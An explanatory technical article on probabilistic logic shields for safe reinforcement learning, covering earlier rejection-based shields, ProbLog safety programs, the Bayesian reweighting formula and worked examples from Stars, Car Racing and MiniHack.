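# Probabilistic logic shields for safe reinforcement learning

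## Reinforcement learning and the shields that came before

A probabilistic logic shield is a safety component for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It contains a short, hand-written program of safety rules. It uses these rules and sensor readings to estimate how likely each available action is to be safe, then shifts the learner's choices towards the safer ones. A group centred on KU Leuven in Belgium introduced the method in 2023 as an alternative to earlier shields, which sort actions into safe and unsafe and block the unsafe ones.

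### How the agent learns

At each step, the learner, called the *agent*, is in some *state*. It takes an *action* and receives a new state and a number called the *reward*. For a driving agent, the state could be a camera image, the actions could be accelerating, braking and steering, and the reward could measure progress along the road. The agent learns from the rewards without being told which action was right.

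The standard mathematical model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Most of the safety problem arises because the agent usually does not know $T$ or $R$ in advance and has to learn what an action does by taking it.

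The agent learns a *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Leuven method, uses a car as its example. Given the scene ahead, the car's network assigns a probability of 0.5 to accelerating, 0.2 to turning right, and 0.1 each to doing nothing, braking and turning left. The agent then draws one action at random from this distribution, so it occasionally tries even low-probability actions.

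Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to raise the expected total of discounted rewards, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. *Policy gradient* methods do this by repeatedly estimating which small change in the weights would raise $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{t \ge 0} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \cdot \Psi_t \,\big]$$

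The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely, and $\Psi_t$ is an estimate of how well things went after that action. Multiplying the two makes actions that turned out well more likely and actions that turned out badly less likely, in proportion to the result. Suppose the car accelerates and $\Psi_t$ is 1. If the network's last layer uses the softmax function to turn raw scores into probabilities, the gradient on the raw score for accelerating is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, the one for turning right is $-0.2$, and the other three are $-0.1$ each. The subscript on the expectation means that the average is over episodes in which the agent acted according to $\pi_\theta$ itself. A shield that changes the agent's actions can break that condition.

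Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a refinement of the policy gradient that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. It collects a batch of experience, uses it for several rounds of updates, and limits how far each update can move the policy. Yang and colleagues trained all their agents with PPO, collecting 2,048 steps at a time and making 15 passes over each batch. Their networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The main earlier shield they compare against also uses PPO. Papers in this area often use "PPO" alone to mean the agent without a shield.

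### Why a penalty is not enough

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, traces the danger of reinforcement learning to exploration, because an agent learns what its actions do partly by trying some whose consequences it cannot yet predict. An agent that has never driven off a cliff, for example, has no data about doing so. Such mistakes are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot or a real road the agent may cause an accident before it learns to avoid one.

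Unshielded agents make many such mistakes even in toy problems. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) counted thousands of unsafe actions by an unshielded PPO agent in each of four small test environments. The mistakes do not always stop once the agent is good at its task. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent in a grid world with a slippery cliff above lava reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

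The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something dangerous. This helps, but the agent learns from a penalty only by incurring it, so the penalty does not prevent the first accidents. The agent also maximizes an expected total, so a rare disaster can be worth the risk. If a crash loses 100 points and a shortcut has a 1% chance of causing one, the expected loss is one point, and the agent comes out ahead on average if the shortcut saves two. The designer can raise the penalty, but the right size depends on rewards and probabilities that the designer generally does not know. Hunt and colleagues call the choice of penalty brittle for this reason.

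*Constraint-sensitive policy optimization*, or *CSPO* (2026), briefly analyzes penalty methods. With a smooth penalty, such as the square of the amount by which the agent exceeds its limit, the penalized problem generally becomes equivalent to the original constrained problem only as the penalty coefficient goes to infinity. Some penalties with a kink can achieve this at a finite coefficient, under further conditions. In practice, though, large coefficients make the gradient estimates noisier and can leave the agent overly cautious.

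Rewards can also encourage unsafe behavior. In one of Hunt and colleagues' environments, the agent earns a reward for cleaning up each of the small messes scattered among obstacles. When the agent hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new messes appear in its place. Each new mess is worth a reward, so an agent that only maximizes reward has a reason to crash on purpose.

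### The first shields for learning agents

A *shield* is a component between the policy and the environment that blocks or changes actions on safety grounds, so the safety rule is enforced separately from the reward. Roderick Bloem and others proposed the idea in 2015 for reactive systems, programs such as controllers that respond continuously to their inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI in 2018) applied it to reinforcement learning.

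Their construction needs a safety specification and an abstract model of the environment. The specification is written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. The model can be very coarse and needs no probabilities, but it has to allow for everything the real environment might do.

Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the inlet valve is open. The specification requires the level to stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve to keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The specification doesn't state this limit, but it follows from these requirements, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds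 and can add 6 litres in that time. From 94 litres, with no outflow, the tank could reach 100.

An algorithm derives such limits by solving a game. It combines the specification and the model into a graph in which the environment picks the next observation and the agent picks the next action. It marks the states that violate the specification, then works backwards, adding every state from which the environment could force a violation. The remaining states form the *winning region*, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent inside it. For the tank, the game has 602 states and the computation took less than a second. Working backwards lets a shield slow a car well before the cliff edge, while braking can still help. The shield also interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if some behaviour consistent with the model could lead from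 it to a violation.

Engineers can attach a shield to the agent in two places. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose, and substitutes a safe action if the choice was unsafe. Engineers must then decide what the agent should learn about the rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either penalizing the unsafe choice or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. With either method, the agent may still prefer unsafe actions at the end of training, so the shield has to stay on after deployment.

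In a driving task, the shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing when the experiment ended. In a nine-by-nine grid world, a shielded agent reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions did not. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the agent steers a submarine with a limited oxygen supply, the shield left the score about the same and prevented every violation of its two rules.

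All of this depends on the model, so a shield cannot protect against a hazard that its model leaves out. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, though they argue that no method can determine which actions to forbid without some such knowledge. In their construction, if the environment does something that the model rules out, the game counts as won for the agent, and the guarantee no longer holds from then on. Könighofer and colleagues include this dependence on the model among the main points of their survey. Later work relaxed other parts of the scheme. For instance, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) computed shields from probabilistic models in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*.

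### Shielding an agent that sees only images

The *Seaquest* agent learned from screen images, but its shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator's internal state. A robot with a camera has no such access. Hunt and colleagues developed Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL) to address this problem, and it became the main point of comparison for the Leuven method.

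VSRL puts an object detector in front of the shield. Before reinforcement learning starts, the detector trains on synthetic pictures made by pasting one image of each dangerous object onto a background at random positions. During learning, it turns every camera image into a list of object positions. Objects that matter only for reward need no detector, because the policy still receives the whole image.

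A monitor then takes the list and the proposed action and returns safe or unsafe. The researchers derive it beforehand from a model of the motion, using a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. For a point moving along a line towards an obstacle, with speed $v$, maximum braking $B$ and a control interval $T$, the monitor allows acceleration $a$ only if

$$2B(d - \epsilon) > v^2 + (a + B)(aT^2 + 2Tv)$$

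where $d$ is the measured gap and $\epsilon$ a margin for error in the measurement. Dividing by $2B$ and rearranging gives an ordinary driving rule: the gap, less the margin, has to exceed the distance covered during one more interval at acceleration $a$ plus the braking distance from the speed then reached. At 10 metres a second, with braking of 5 and acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and an interval of half a second, that comes to 17.35 metres.

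If the monitor rejects the action, VSRL replaces it with one drawn uniformly at random from the actions that pass. In Yang and colleagues' description of this family of shields, the agent instead keeps drawing from its own policy until the shield accepts an action. Hunt and colleagues had considered restricting the policy to its safe actions in this way but decided against it because they thought it might interfere with training.

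The experiments covered four simple simulated environments, with at least four runs of each method. The table gives median values.

| Environment | PPO, final reward | PPO, unsafe actions in training | VSRL, final reward | VSRL, unsafe actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Xs, avoiding Os | 10.5 | 7,500 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
| Finding a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
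| Cleaning up messes | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

A theorem supports the figure of zero, but it assumes that the motion model is right and that the detector places every relevant object within a distance $\epsilon$ of its true position. Such accurate detection is plausible in a clean two-dimensional scene whose objects look just like the training pictures, but much less plausible on a street at dusk.

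### What the Leuven group objected to

Yang and colleagues start from three criticisms of shields of this kind, which they call *rejection-based*. The first is that these shields classify actions as either safe or unsafe, when most real actions carry some degree of risk. For example, it is rarely certain whether accelerating towards a junction will end in a crash.

They also object that these shields assume perfect sensors. This is a bit too strong for VSRL, since its margin $\epsilon$ allows for errors of position, though not for objects that the detector misses altogether. The detector's network produces a probability at each point of the image, but VSRL reduces this to a yes or no by discarding any detection below 0.5. If a hazard is detected with probability 0.45, the monitor treats the space as empty, even though the network's output indicated that something might be there.

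The last complaint is that the agent updates its policy as if the shield had never intervened, so it may fail to learn the best safe policy even when its safety information is perfect.

A probabilistic logic shield combines sensor readings, safety rules and the policy in one program. The program is written in ProbLog, a KU Leuven language for combining logical rules with uncertain facts, and it outputs revised action probabilities rather than a verdict on a single action. Wen-Chi Yang, Giuseppe Marra and Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven developed the method with Gavin Rens and presented it in 2023 at IJCAI, a major international conference on artificial intelligence. The paper won a distinguished paper award at the conference, according to AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023). The work was the second of three contributions in Yang's doctoral project, *A StarAI Approach to Safety in Learning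 Systems*, which ran from September 2018 to June 2023.

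## The safety program: rules, sensor readings and the policy in ProbLog

Yang and colleagues' programs for their test games each take up less than a page. They are written in ProbLog, an extension of Prolog, a language in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. ProbLog adds probabilities, so the computer also works out how likely each conclusion is.

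### Facts, rules and possible worlds

In a plain logic program, a *fact* such as `obstc(front).` means that there is an obstacle in front. A *rule* has a conclusion and some conditions:

```
crash :- obstc(front), act(accel).
```

This reads "there is a crash if there is an obstacle in front and the car accelerates". The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", a semicolon between conditions means "or", and `not` negates what follows it. Names that start with a capital letter are variables. Anything that does not follow from the facts and rules counts as false, including any danger that no rule describes.

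In ProbLog, the programmer can put a probability in front of a fact. For example, `0.8::obstc(front).` means that there is an obstacle in front with probability 0.8. ProbLog assumes that all such facts are independent, so the programmer has to use rules to express any dependence between events.

A choice between several alternatives needs an *annotated disjunction*, a notation that comes from Vennekens, Verbaeten and Bruynooghe, in *Logic Programs with Annotated Disjunctions*, also from Leuven. The car's policy from the driving example looks like this:

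```
0.5::act(accel); 0.2::act(right); 0.1::act(brake);
0.1::act(nothing); 0.1::act(left).
```

Exactly one of the five alternatives holds, because a policy's probabilities always sum to 1. If they summed to less than 1, the remainder would be the probability that none of the alternatives holds, according to the ProbLog manual.

Rules can carry probabilities too. If accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash nine times out of ten, the programmer can put `0.9::` in front of the crash rule. This is shorthand for an ordinary rule with an extra uncertain fact among its conditions, here called `hit`:

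```
0.9::hit.
crash :- obstc(front), act(accel), hit.
```

All the uncertainty therefore sits in the facts, and the rules are ordinary logic. A *possible world* is one complete way of settling which of the uncertain facts are true. Because the facts are independent, the probability of a world $w$ is a product, with a factor $p_i$ for each fact that is true in it and $1 - p_i$ for each fact that is false:

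$$P(w) = \prod_{f_i \in w} p_i \prod_{f_i \notin w} (1 - p_i)$$

The rules then settle everything else in that world, including whether there is a crash. A *query* asks for the probability of some statement $q$, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the worlds in which $q$ follows:

$$P(q) = \sum_{w \,\models\, q} P(w)$$

The user can also ask for the probability of $q$ given evidence $E$, which is $P(q, E) / P(E)$.

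Suppose the car accelerates. Two uncertain facts now decide whether it crashes, which makes four worlds:

| Obstacle in front | `hit` | Probability | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | yes |
| true | false | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | no |
| false | true | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | no |
| false | false | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | no |

The three worlds without a crash add up to 0.28, or $1 - 0.72$, so accelerating is safe with probability 0.28.

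### The three parts of a shield program

A shield program combines the policy, the sensor readings and the safety rules. The policy is the annotated disjunction above. The sensor readings are probabilistic facts. In the driving example, the car faces a red light with another vehicle to its right, and the sensors report an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, on the left with 0.2 and on the right with 0.5. The rules are the part that a person writes. The account on AIhub gives all of them for this example. Besides the rule for accelerating, there is one for turning left into an obstacle on the left and one for turning right into an obstacle on the right, each with a crash probability of 0.4. A final line defines safety:

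```
safe :- not(crash).
```

The rules stay the same throughout training, while the numbers in the policy and the sensor facts change with every new observation. Yang and colleagues put three queries to this one program:

- *Action safety*, $P(\text{safe} \mid a)$, is the probability of `safe` given that the car takes action $a$.
- *Policy safety*, $P(\text{safe})$, is the probability of `safe` when the action is still open, which averages over everything the policy might do.
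- The *shielded policy*, $P(a \mid \text{safe})$, is the probability of each action given that `safe` holds.

Turning left has an action safety of $1 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.92$, turning right has 0.8, and braking and doing nothing each have 1. Weighting these values, and the 0.28 for accelerating, by the policy's probabilities gives a policy safety of 0.592. Shielding lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.24, using the reweighting formula derived in the next section.

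With five actions, three sensor facts and three uncertain rules, even this small program has $5 \times 2^3 \times 2^3 = 320$ possible worlds. ProbLog compiles the program into a circuit to avoid listing them all.

The probabilities the policy assigns to actions don't affect action safety. In the full program, the worlds in which the car accelerates and stays safe have a total probability of 0.14. Dividing by the 0.5 probability of accelerating gives 0.28 again, and any other nonzero probability of accelerating would cancel in the same way.

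The value of 1 for doing nothing may be too high, since a moving car that coasts towards an obstacle can hit it. No rule in the example covers coasting, so `safe` holds in every world in which the car does nothing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) defines action safety as a probability "according to the encoded specification", so its accuracy depends on the rules and the sensor readings.

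The method does not require ProbLog, and Yang and colleagues mention Bayesian networks, which represent dependencies between uncertain quantities as a graph, as one alternative. They find ProbLog convenient because it is a full programming language and they can differentiate its results with respect to the input probabilities, which training requires. Later work has mostly kept ProbLog. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study from outside Leuven, uses the same three queries and treats "shield" and "ProbLog program" as synonyms.

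### How a network supplies a probability

In the driving example, the sensor readings are given. In practice, they must be computed from input such as a camera image, usually by a neural network. A *neural predicate* is a fact whose probability is the output of a network. The programmer writes `f0::fire(0,1).`, and at each step the system replaces `f0` with the network's current probability that there is fire in the cell above.

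A shield has two such networks, and both receive the same image. The policy network outputs the probabilities of the actions, which sum to 1 as an annotated disjunction requires. The sensor network has one output for each sensor fact, and a sigmoid function maps each output separately to a value between 0 and 1. These values need not sum to 1, since there can be fire in several neighbouring cells or in none.

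Yang and colleagues trained their sensor networks before reinforcement learning began and then left them unchanged. They generated 3,000 random pictures for Stars and Pacman, each with 30 fires and 30 stars, and 2,000 for Car Racing. They chose these numbers to get the networks above 99% accuracy on 100 validation examples. The program uses the networks' outputs as probabilities, so an output of 0.6 should mean that there is fire in six out of ten such cases. A network can be highly accurate without its intermediate values having that meaning.

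A sensor can also be ordinary code. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Debot, Venturato and colleagues built shields for MiniHack, a toolkit for making small dungeon games. MiniHack provides symbolic observations, so their sensor functions can check directly whether lava is next to the agent. To add a shield in their software, the user writes a function that turns an observation into sensor values and a ProbLog file that contains the rules.

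### Stars

Stars is a game on a 15-by-15 grid in which the agent collects stars and must avoid stationary fires. The shield program starts with the policy, an annotated disjunction over staying put and moving up, down, left or right. The policy network fills in the probabilities, which are represented by the placeholders `a0` to `a4`.

Four sensor facts follow, one for each neighbouring cell. The coordinates are relative to the agent, so `f0::fire(0,1).` is the reading for the cell above and `f2::fire(-1,0).` is the reading for the cell to the left.

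Five facts with probability 1 describe where each action takes the agent. For example, `xagent(up,0,1).` means that moving up takes the agent to the cell above, and `xagent(stay,0,0).` means that staying keeps it in the same cell.

The program ends with two rules:

```
crash :- act(A), xagent(A,X,Y), fire(X,Y).
safe :- not(crash).
```

The crash rule covers every direction because ProbLog tries all values of the variables `A`, `X` and `Y`. There is a crash if the agent takes action `A`, that action leads to the cell `(X,Y)`, and there is fire in that cell. If the sensors give a fire probability of 0.6 above, 0.1 below, 0.1 on the left and 0.4 on the right, then moving up has a safety of 0.4, down 0.9, left 0.9 and right 0.6. Staying put always has a safety of 1, since the program has no sensor for the agent's own cell.

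The program leaves out stars, rewards, the agent's position on the grid and any fire more than one cell away, none of which affects safety in the basic version of the game. The fires are stationary, every move goes where the agent intended, and the agent can always stay where it is, so with accurate sensor readings, looking more than one step ahead never makes it safer.

The harder version of Stars breaks one of these conditions. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. The `xagent` facts do not include this slipping. If there is certainly fire on the left and nowhere else, the program gives moving up a safety of 1, but the true value is 0.95.

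The rules could have included the chance of slipping. *Relational Neurosymbolic Sequential Reasoning* (Venturato, 2025) prints the MiniHack shields in full, including one for Lava Lake, a game with a slippery floor and the same slip probabilities. That shield describes moving up with an annotated disjunction that gives `transition(up,up)` a probability of 0.9, and `transition(up,left)` and `transition(up,right)` 0.05 each.

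If lava is certainly on the left and nowhere else, this shield correctly computes the safety of moving up as 0.95. The correction takes only four such statements, one for each direction, but whoever writes the program has to know the slip probabilities.

### Car Racing

In Car Racing the agent drives around a track and should stay off the grass. The original game has continuous controls for steering, accelerating and braking. ProbLog handles only discrete actions, and the Leuven group replaced the controls with five fixed ones: do nothing, accelerate, brake, turn left and turn right. The program declares these as the policy and adds three sensor facts, `grass(front)`, `grass(left)` and `grass(right)`. Its central rule is this:

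```
ingrass :-
    grass(left), not(grass(right)),
    (act(left); act(accel)).
```

The car ends up in the grass if it turns left or accelerates when there is grass on its left but not on its right. Another rule covers the opposite case, where the car turns right or accelerates when there is grass only on its right. The last line defines `safe` as `not(ingrass)`.

Suppose the sensors report grass on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.1. The probability of grass only on the left is then $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$, and the probability of grass only on the right is $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$. Turning left has a safety of 0.37, turning right 0.97 and accelerating 0.34. Braking and doing nothing have a safety of 1.

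This program leaves out far more of its environment than the one for Stars. It declares `grass(front)` but no rule uses it, so grass straight ahead has no effect on any action's safety. If there is grass on both sides, neither rule applies and every action counts as safe, even for a car that has already left the track. The program also leaves out speed. A fast car that does nothing has an action safety of 1, even though it will leave the track at the next bend. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors do not capture the car's inertia and are not enough on their own to keep it off the grass.

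Car Racing also shows where the independence assumption can matter. In Stars, each move depends on a single reading, so the assumption doesn't affect action safety. Here the rules combine two readings. If both sides read 0.5, the program computes a probability of 0.5 that there is grass on exactly one side, and accelerating gets a safety of 0.5. But suppose the readings are 0.5 because the image is blurred, and it shows grass either on both sides or on neither. Under the program's own rules, accelerating should then have a safety of 1. If the image instead shows grass on one side but not which, the safety should be 0. The readings are the same in both cases, so the program computes 0.5 for each. The problem disappears when all the readings are close to 0 or 1.

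### What the author of the rules has to know

A full model of the environment would need transition probabilities for every state of the game. In Stars, if there were ten stars to collect, the agent's position and the set of remaining stars alone would give up to $225 \times 2^{10} = 230{,}400$ states. The shield distinguishes only the 16 combinations of fire and no fire in four cells. It predicts whether the next step is safe, but not what the next state will be, and it contains no rewards. The policy learns the rest of the game from experience.

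Yang and colleagues present this as an advantage over approaches that need the whole Markov decision process. The advantage is smaller over the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, whose models can also be coarse but must cover everything the environment might do. A ProbLog shield runs with whatever rules its author supplies, even if they have large gaps.

Whoever writes the safety program still has to know which facts matter for safety, have a sensor for each of them, and understand what every action does. This can take some thought even in a small game. In Monster Room, a MiniHack game that Venturato describes, a monster chases the agent and moves only on every other step. A monster two cells away can still attack, because it and the agent may step into the same cell at the same time. The shield therefore has 17 sensor values: four for walls, four for monsters in adjacent cells, four for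 diagonal cells, four for cells two steps away, and one for whether the monster can move this turn. One rule treats walking into a wall as unsafe when an adjacent monster can move, because the agent would waste its turn.

Any probabilities on rules also have to be accurate. The Stars and Car Racing rules have none, but in the driving example somebody has to decide that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9 and not 0.7. ProbLog can estimate such probabilities from examples if the programmer marks them as unknown, but this requires data about crashes or near-crashes.

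Some shields use these probabilities to guide the agent towards its goal rather than to describe a danger. In Key Room, another of the MiniHack games, the agent cannot die, but the shield has a rule that makes a move "unsafe" with probability 0.9 if the agent has no key, the door is closed and the move does not lead to the key. A similar rule steers an agent with the key towards the door. The 0.9 sets how strongly the shield pushes the agent to get the key first and then go to the door. The query for "safety" therefore returns the probability of whatever the program defines as safe.

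For hazards that develop over several steps, whoever writes the safety program also has to write rules for how the agent and its surroundings will move in the meantime. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* notes that a ProbLog program can represent these future transitions, but that specifying them exactly may be cumbersome.

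## Reweighting actions by estimated safety

Once the safety program has produced an action safety for every action, the shield computes the new policy with a single formula. Yang and colleagues define the shielded policy $\pi^+$ as

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\;\pi(a \mid s), \qquad P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_{a} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

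The shield multiplies each action's base probability by its action safety, then divides by the policy safety so that the results sum to 1. An action therefore gains probability if it is safer than the policy's average and loses probability if it is less safe.

In the driving example, the shield multiplies the probability of accelerating by $0.28/0.592 = 0.47$, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.24. Turning right has a one-in-five chance of a crash, but its safety of 0.8 is above the average of 0.592, so its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.27. This raises the chance that the car turns right and crashes from 4% to 5.4%, but the overall chance of a crash falls from 41% to 24% because the car accelerates less.

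The formula is Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior, the action safety as the likelihood and the shielded policy as the posterior. Venturato calls it a "Bayesian renormalization". The shielded probability of action $a$ is the probability that an agent following the base policy chose $a$, given that the step turned out to be safe.

The rule is often easier to use as a statement about two actions at a time. The policy safety cancels when one shielded probability is divided by another:

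$$\frac{\pi^+(a \mid s)}{\pi^+(b \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{safe} \mid s, b)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

If one action is half as safe as another, the shield halves the odds of choosing it over the other, regardless of the rest of the policy.

### An agent next to lava

Debot and colleagues illustrate the method with a MiniHack agent that can move in four directions and may have lava beside it. The base policy strongly prefers moving right, where the sensors report lava with probability 0.9. The rules define moving into lava as unsafe, so the safety of each move is 1 minus the reported probability of lava in that direction.

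| Action | Base probability | Lava reading | Action safety | Base probability × safety | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The products add up to 0.36, which is the policy safety. Suppose 1,000 agents stood in this position and followed the base policy. About 360 would survive the step: 90 that went left, 70 that went right and 200 that went down. Each action's shielded probability is its share of the survivors, so left gets 90 out of 360, or 0.25.

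The safety of the shielded policy is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.194 \times 0.1 + 0.556 \times 1 = 0.80$. Debot and colleagues report only the shielded probabilities, but the safety of both policies follows from the definition.

Conditioning on safety still leaves a 20% chance of stepping into lava because the shield uses the condition only to choose the new action probabilities. When the agent moves, the lava is still on the right with probability 0.9, and the agent goes that way about one time in five. Moving right accounts for 17.5 of the 20 percentage points, and moving left for the other 2.5.

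Moving up is perfectly safe, but the shielded policy never does it, because shielding only rescales base probabilities and this one is 0. A real network with a softmax output gives every action at least a tiny probability. Even then, shielding can multiply that probability by at most 1 divided by the policy safety, a factor of 2.8 here, so the shielded policy mostly takes actions that were already fairly likely.

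### Why shielding never lowers the estimated safety

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the base policy in every state, according to the safety model's own estimates. Let $X$ be the action safety of an action drawn from the base policy. Its mean, $\mathbb{E}[X]$, is the policy safety before shielding. Putting the shielded policy into the formula for policy safety gives

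$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_a \pi^+(a \mid s)\,P(\text{safe} \mid s, a) = \frac{\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)^2}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{\mathbb{E}[X]}$$

Action safety is squared because it is used twice, once to reweight the actions and once to evaluate the result. Squaring is convex, so $\mathbb{E}[X^2] \ge \mathbb{E}[X]^2$ by Jensen's inequality, and dividing both sides by $\mathbb{E}[X]$ completes the proof.

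The size of the improvement also follows from the definition, although the paper does not derive it. Subtracting the old policy safety from the new one gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{\mathbb{E}[X]} - \mathbb{E}[X] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mathbb{E}[X]^2}{\mathbb{E}[X]} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathbb{E}[X]}$$

In the lava example, the mean of the squares is 0.288 and the variance is $0.288 - 0.36^2 = 0.1584$. Dividing by 0.36 gives 0.44, which is the rise from 0.36 to 0.80. In the driving example, the variance is 0.101 and the rise is 0.17.

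The shield therefore helps most when the policy spreads its probability over actions that differ greatly in safety. It has no effect when all the actions the policy might take are equally safe or equally dangerous. Yang and colleagues word their proposition as "always safer", but they prove only "at least as safe".

*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) extends the proposition to several agents that each have a shield, and states that the joint policy becomes strictly safer whenever some agent's base policy violates its shield. This claim is too strong if "violates" just means a policy safety below 1. An agent whose every action has a safety of 0.5 is clearly unsafe, but the safety of its actions has zero variance, so the shield leaves its policy unchanged.

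The proof uses the same estimates of action safety for both policies, so it does not cover errors in those estimates. Its result also holds only on average. As Chatterji and Acar point out, the method does not guarantee that any particular step is safe, and an agent that takes many steps faces the remaining risk at each one.

### Hard rejection on the same readings

In their experiments, Yang and colleagues rounded the sensor readings to 0 or 1 for the VSRL agents. Rounding the lava readings the same way makes lava certain on the right and absent elsewhere. The shield then rejects moving right, so an agent that keeps drawing from its base policy until the shield accepts an action goes left with probability $0.1/0.3 = 0.33$ and down with probability 0.67.

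Under the original, unrounded readings, this policy has a safety of $0.33 \times 0.9 + 0.67 \times 1 = 0.97$. Given the same readings, the agent with the cruder shield therefore steps into lava about 3% of the time, and the agent with the probabilistic shield 20% of the time. This comparison is not in the papers, but it follows from the definitions of the two shields. VSRL's own rule of uniform replacement also gives a safety of 0.97.

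Reweighting becomes safer than the hard shield if the reading on the right is 0.4 instead of 0.9. Rounding turns 0.4 into 0, so the hard shield permits every move and the policy safety stays at its base value of 0.71. Reweighting raises it to 0.75.

A designer could also give the hard shield a stricter threshold, such as rejecting any action with an estimated risk above 0.3. The shield would then reject moving right in both cases and reach 0.97 each time. So the safety of the next step can't be the only reason for reweighting. If it were, the agent should always take the safest action, which here means moving up or down.

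What reweighting does is strike a compromise between safety and the base policy's preferences. It follows from the definition that, among all possible policies $q$, the shielded policy is the one that minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) + \sum_a q(a)\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)}$$

The first term penalizes $q$ for departing from the base policy, and the second penalizes it for risk. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With natural logarithms, the total penalty in the lava example is 1.02 for the shielded policy, 1.24 for the hard shield's policy, and 1.62 for the base policy. Always going down carries no risk, but its penalty is 1.61 because it is far from the base policy.

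Such a compromise can be useful because the reading of 0.9 leaves a 10% chance that there is no lava on the right, and the goal might be on that side. A false alarm can make a hard shield block the only route for as long as the alarm lasts, while a reweighted policy will sometimes try that route. Chatterji and Acar add that an agent can learn from the unsafe actions that get through. This argument is reasonable in a simulator, where a death only ends one episode, but weaker for a car on a road.

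The formula has no setting for how much risk is acceptable, so a designer who wants a more cautious shield has to change the safety program or the way the agent trains.

### When the policy is confident and wrong

By the rule about pairs of actions, reweighting is weakest when the base policy strongly prefers a less safe action. Suppose the lava readings are the same as before, but the base policy gives moving right a probability of 0.99 and moving down 0.01. The odds in favour of right are 99 to 1. Moving right is a tenth as safe as moving down, so the shield cuts the odds to 9.9 to 1, and the agent still goes right with probability $9.9/10.9 = 0.91$.

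These figures and the small gain in safety follow from the definition. Shielding raises the policy safety only from 0.109 to 0.183 because the policy almost always takes the same action, which keeps the variance of action safety at just 0.008. A hard shield using the same readings would reject the move right and send the agent down every time.

The shielded agent would go right less than half the time only if the safety of going right were below about 0.01. This requires a lava reading above 0.99, which a sensor network might well produce for a clear picture of lava but not for an unclear one.

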